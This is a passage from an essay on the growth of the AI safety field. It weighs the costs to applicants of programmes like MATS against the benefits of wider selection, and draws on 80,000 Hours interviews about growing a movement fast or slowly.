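A field can benefit from attracting more applicants than it can employ, even if many of those applicants end up worse off. One MATS alumnus had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that their work would make a difference. Another said the programme left them feeling they had no place in the field.

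The shortage of supervisors is one reason people fail to find jobs. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fast-growing teams also want recruits who can soon manage others, and that as a result many people retrain and still can't get hired. In 2023, MATS responded to this concern by saying that some alumni had founded organisations that hired others, and that those who returned to universities or industry could still do relevant work or apply again later.

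Applications alone take a lot of time. One mentor's selection task at MATS takes ten hours. If each of the roughly 2,080 people whom MATS turned down in summer 2026 had spent 20 hours applying, their applications would have taken about 21 years of full-time work. The 12-week fellowships themselves add up to 29 years.

More applicants let a programme choose better people. In the earlier example of 100 places and an imperfect ranking, doubling the 1,000 applicants raised the field's output by 14%, or 28 units a year, where one unit is what an average applicant would produce in a year. Suppose a year of an applicant's other work is also worth one unit. If each of the 1,000 extra applicants spends a month preparing, the field needs about three years to make up for the lost work. If each spends six months, it needs about 18 years. The loss would be smaller if the preparation taught skills that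 are useful in other jobs.

Some people who prepare for work in AI safety are already doing valuable work elsewhere. A commenter on Bergal's essay had met dozens of people working on other good causes who seemed under pressure to switch to AI whatever their skills. Another reader replied that two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk, and that talented people often stay away because they underestimate themselves. Both commenters can be right, so programmes need to give individuals realistic advice. Kairos tries to do this in its decision emails, by nudging some applicants towards other options without making others give up after one rejection.

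Slower outreach helps if the number of posts is catching up with the number of applicants. Otherwise, it only spreads the same disappointment over a longer period. Whatever the pace of outreach, programmes could reduce the harm to applicants by publishing the odds of getting a job and keeping the first stage of applications short.

### Faster or slower?

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* records similar disagreements in interviews about effective altruism. The interviews are several years old, and effective altruism is much broader than AI safety, but the arguments apply to both.

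One interviewee thought every philanthropist should know about effective altruism, and a few thousand talented people would not be enough to achieve its goals. Another wanted it to stay narrow because large movements are hard to manage, and suggested aiming for people in the top 10% for altruism and the top 1% for performance in their own field. But the second interviewee also wanted the movement to grow somewhat faster. A field can be selective and still grow quickly if it has reached only a small share of the people it wants.

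Others cared more about what newcomers would experience. One worried that the movement came across as cold and dismissive, and would have been much happier with faster growth if its tone improved. Another said people were already unhappy about how hard it was to find jobs, and that more growth could make this worse unless the job situation improved.

Whether growth leaves the field worse off also depends on how soon very advanced AI arrives. One interviewee told 80,000 Hours that a movement expecting AI to transform the world soon should not try to become a mass movement. Its leaders would be concentrating on an emergency that their public outreach probably wouldn't mention, which would make the outreach deceptive. If there is more time, the movement should become large, because movements that fail to pass on their ideas and expertise to younger people die out.

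MATS seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It considers rapid growth riskier if advanced AI is far away, because the field then has time for careful research in which each step builds on the last. If advanced AI is close, MATS wants more researchers working in parallel. But the interviewee was discussing how large and broad a movement should become, and MATS how quickly to add researchers. A field with decades left could grow large slowly, while one with only a few years could quickly hire people who need little training without trying to reach the general public.

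Nobody has measured how fast a small field can grow before growth leaves it worse off. In September 2026, MATS advertised for someone to estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor and to help decide how fast the programme should grow. MATS acknowledged in the advert, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be".
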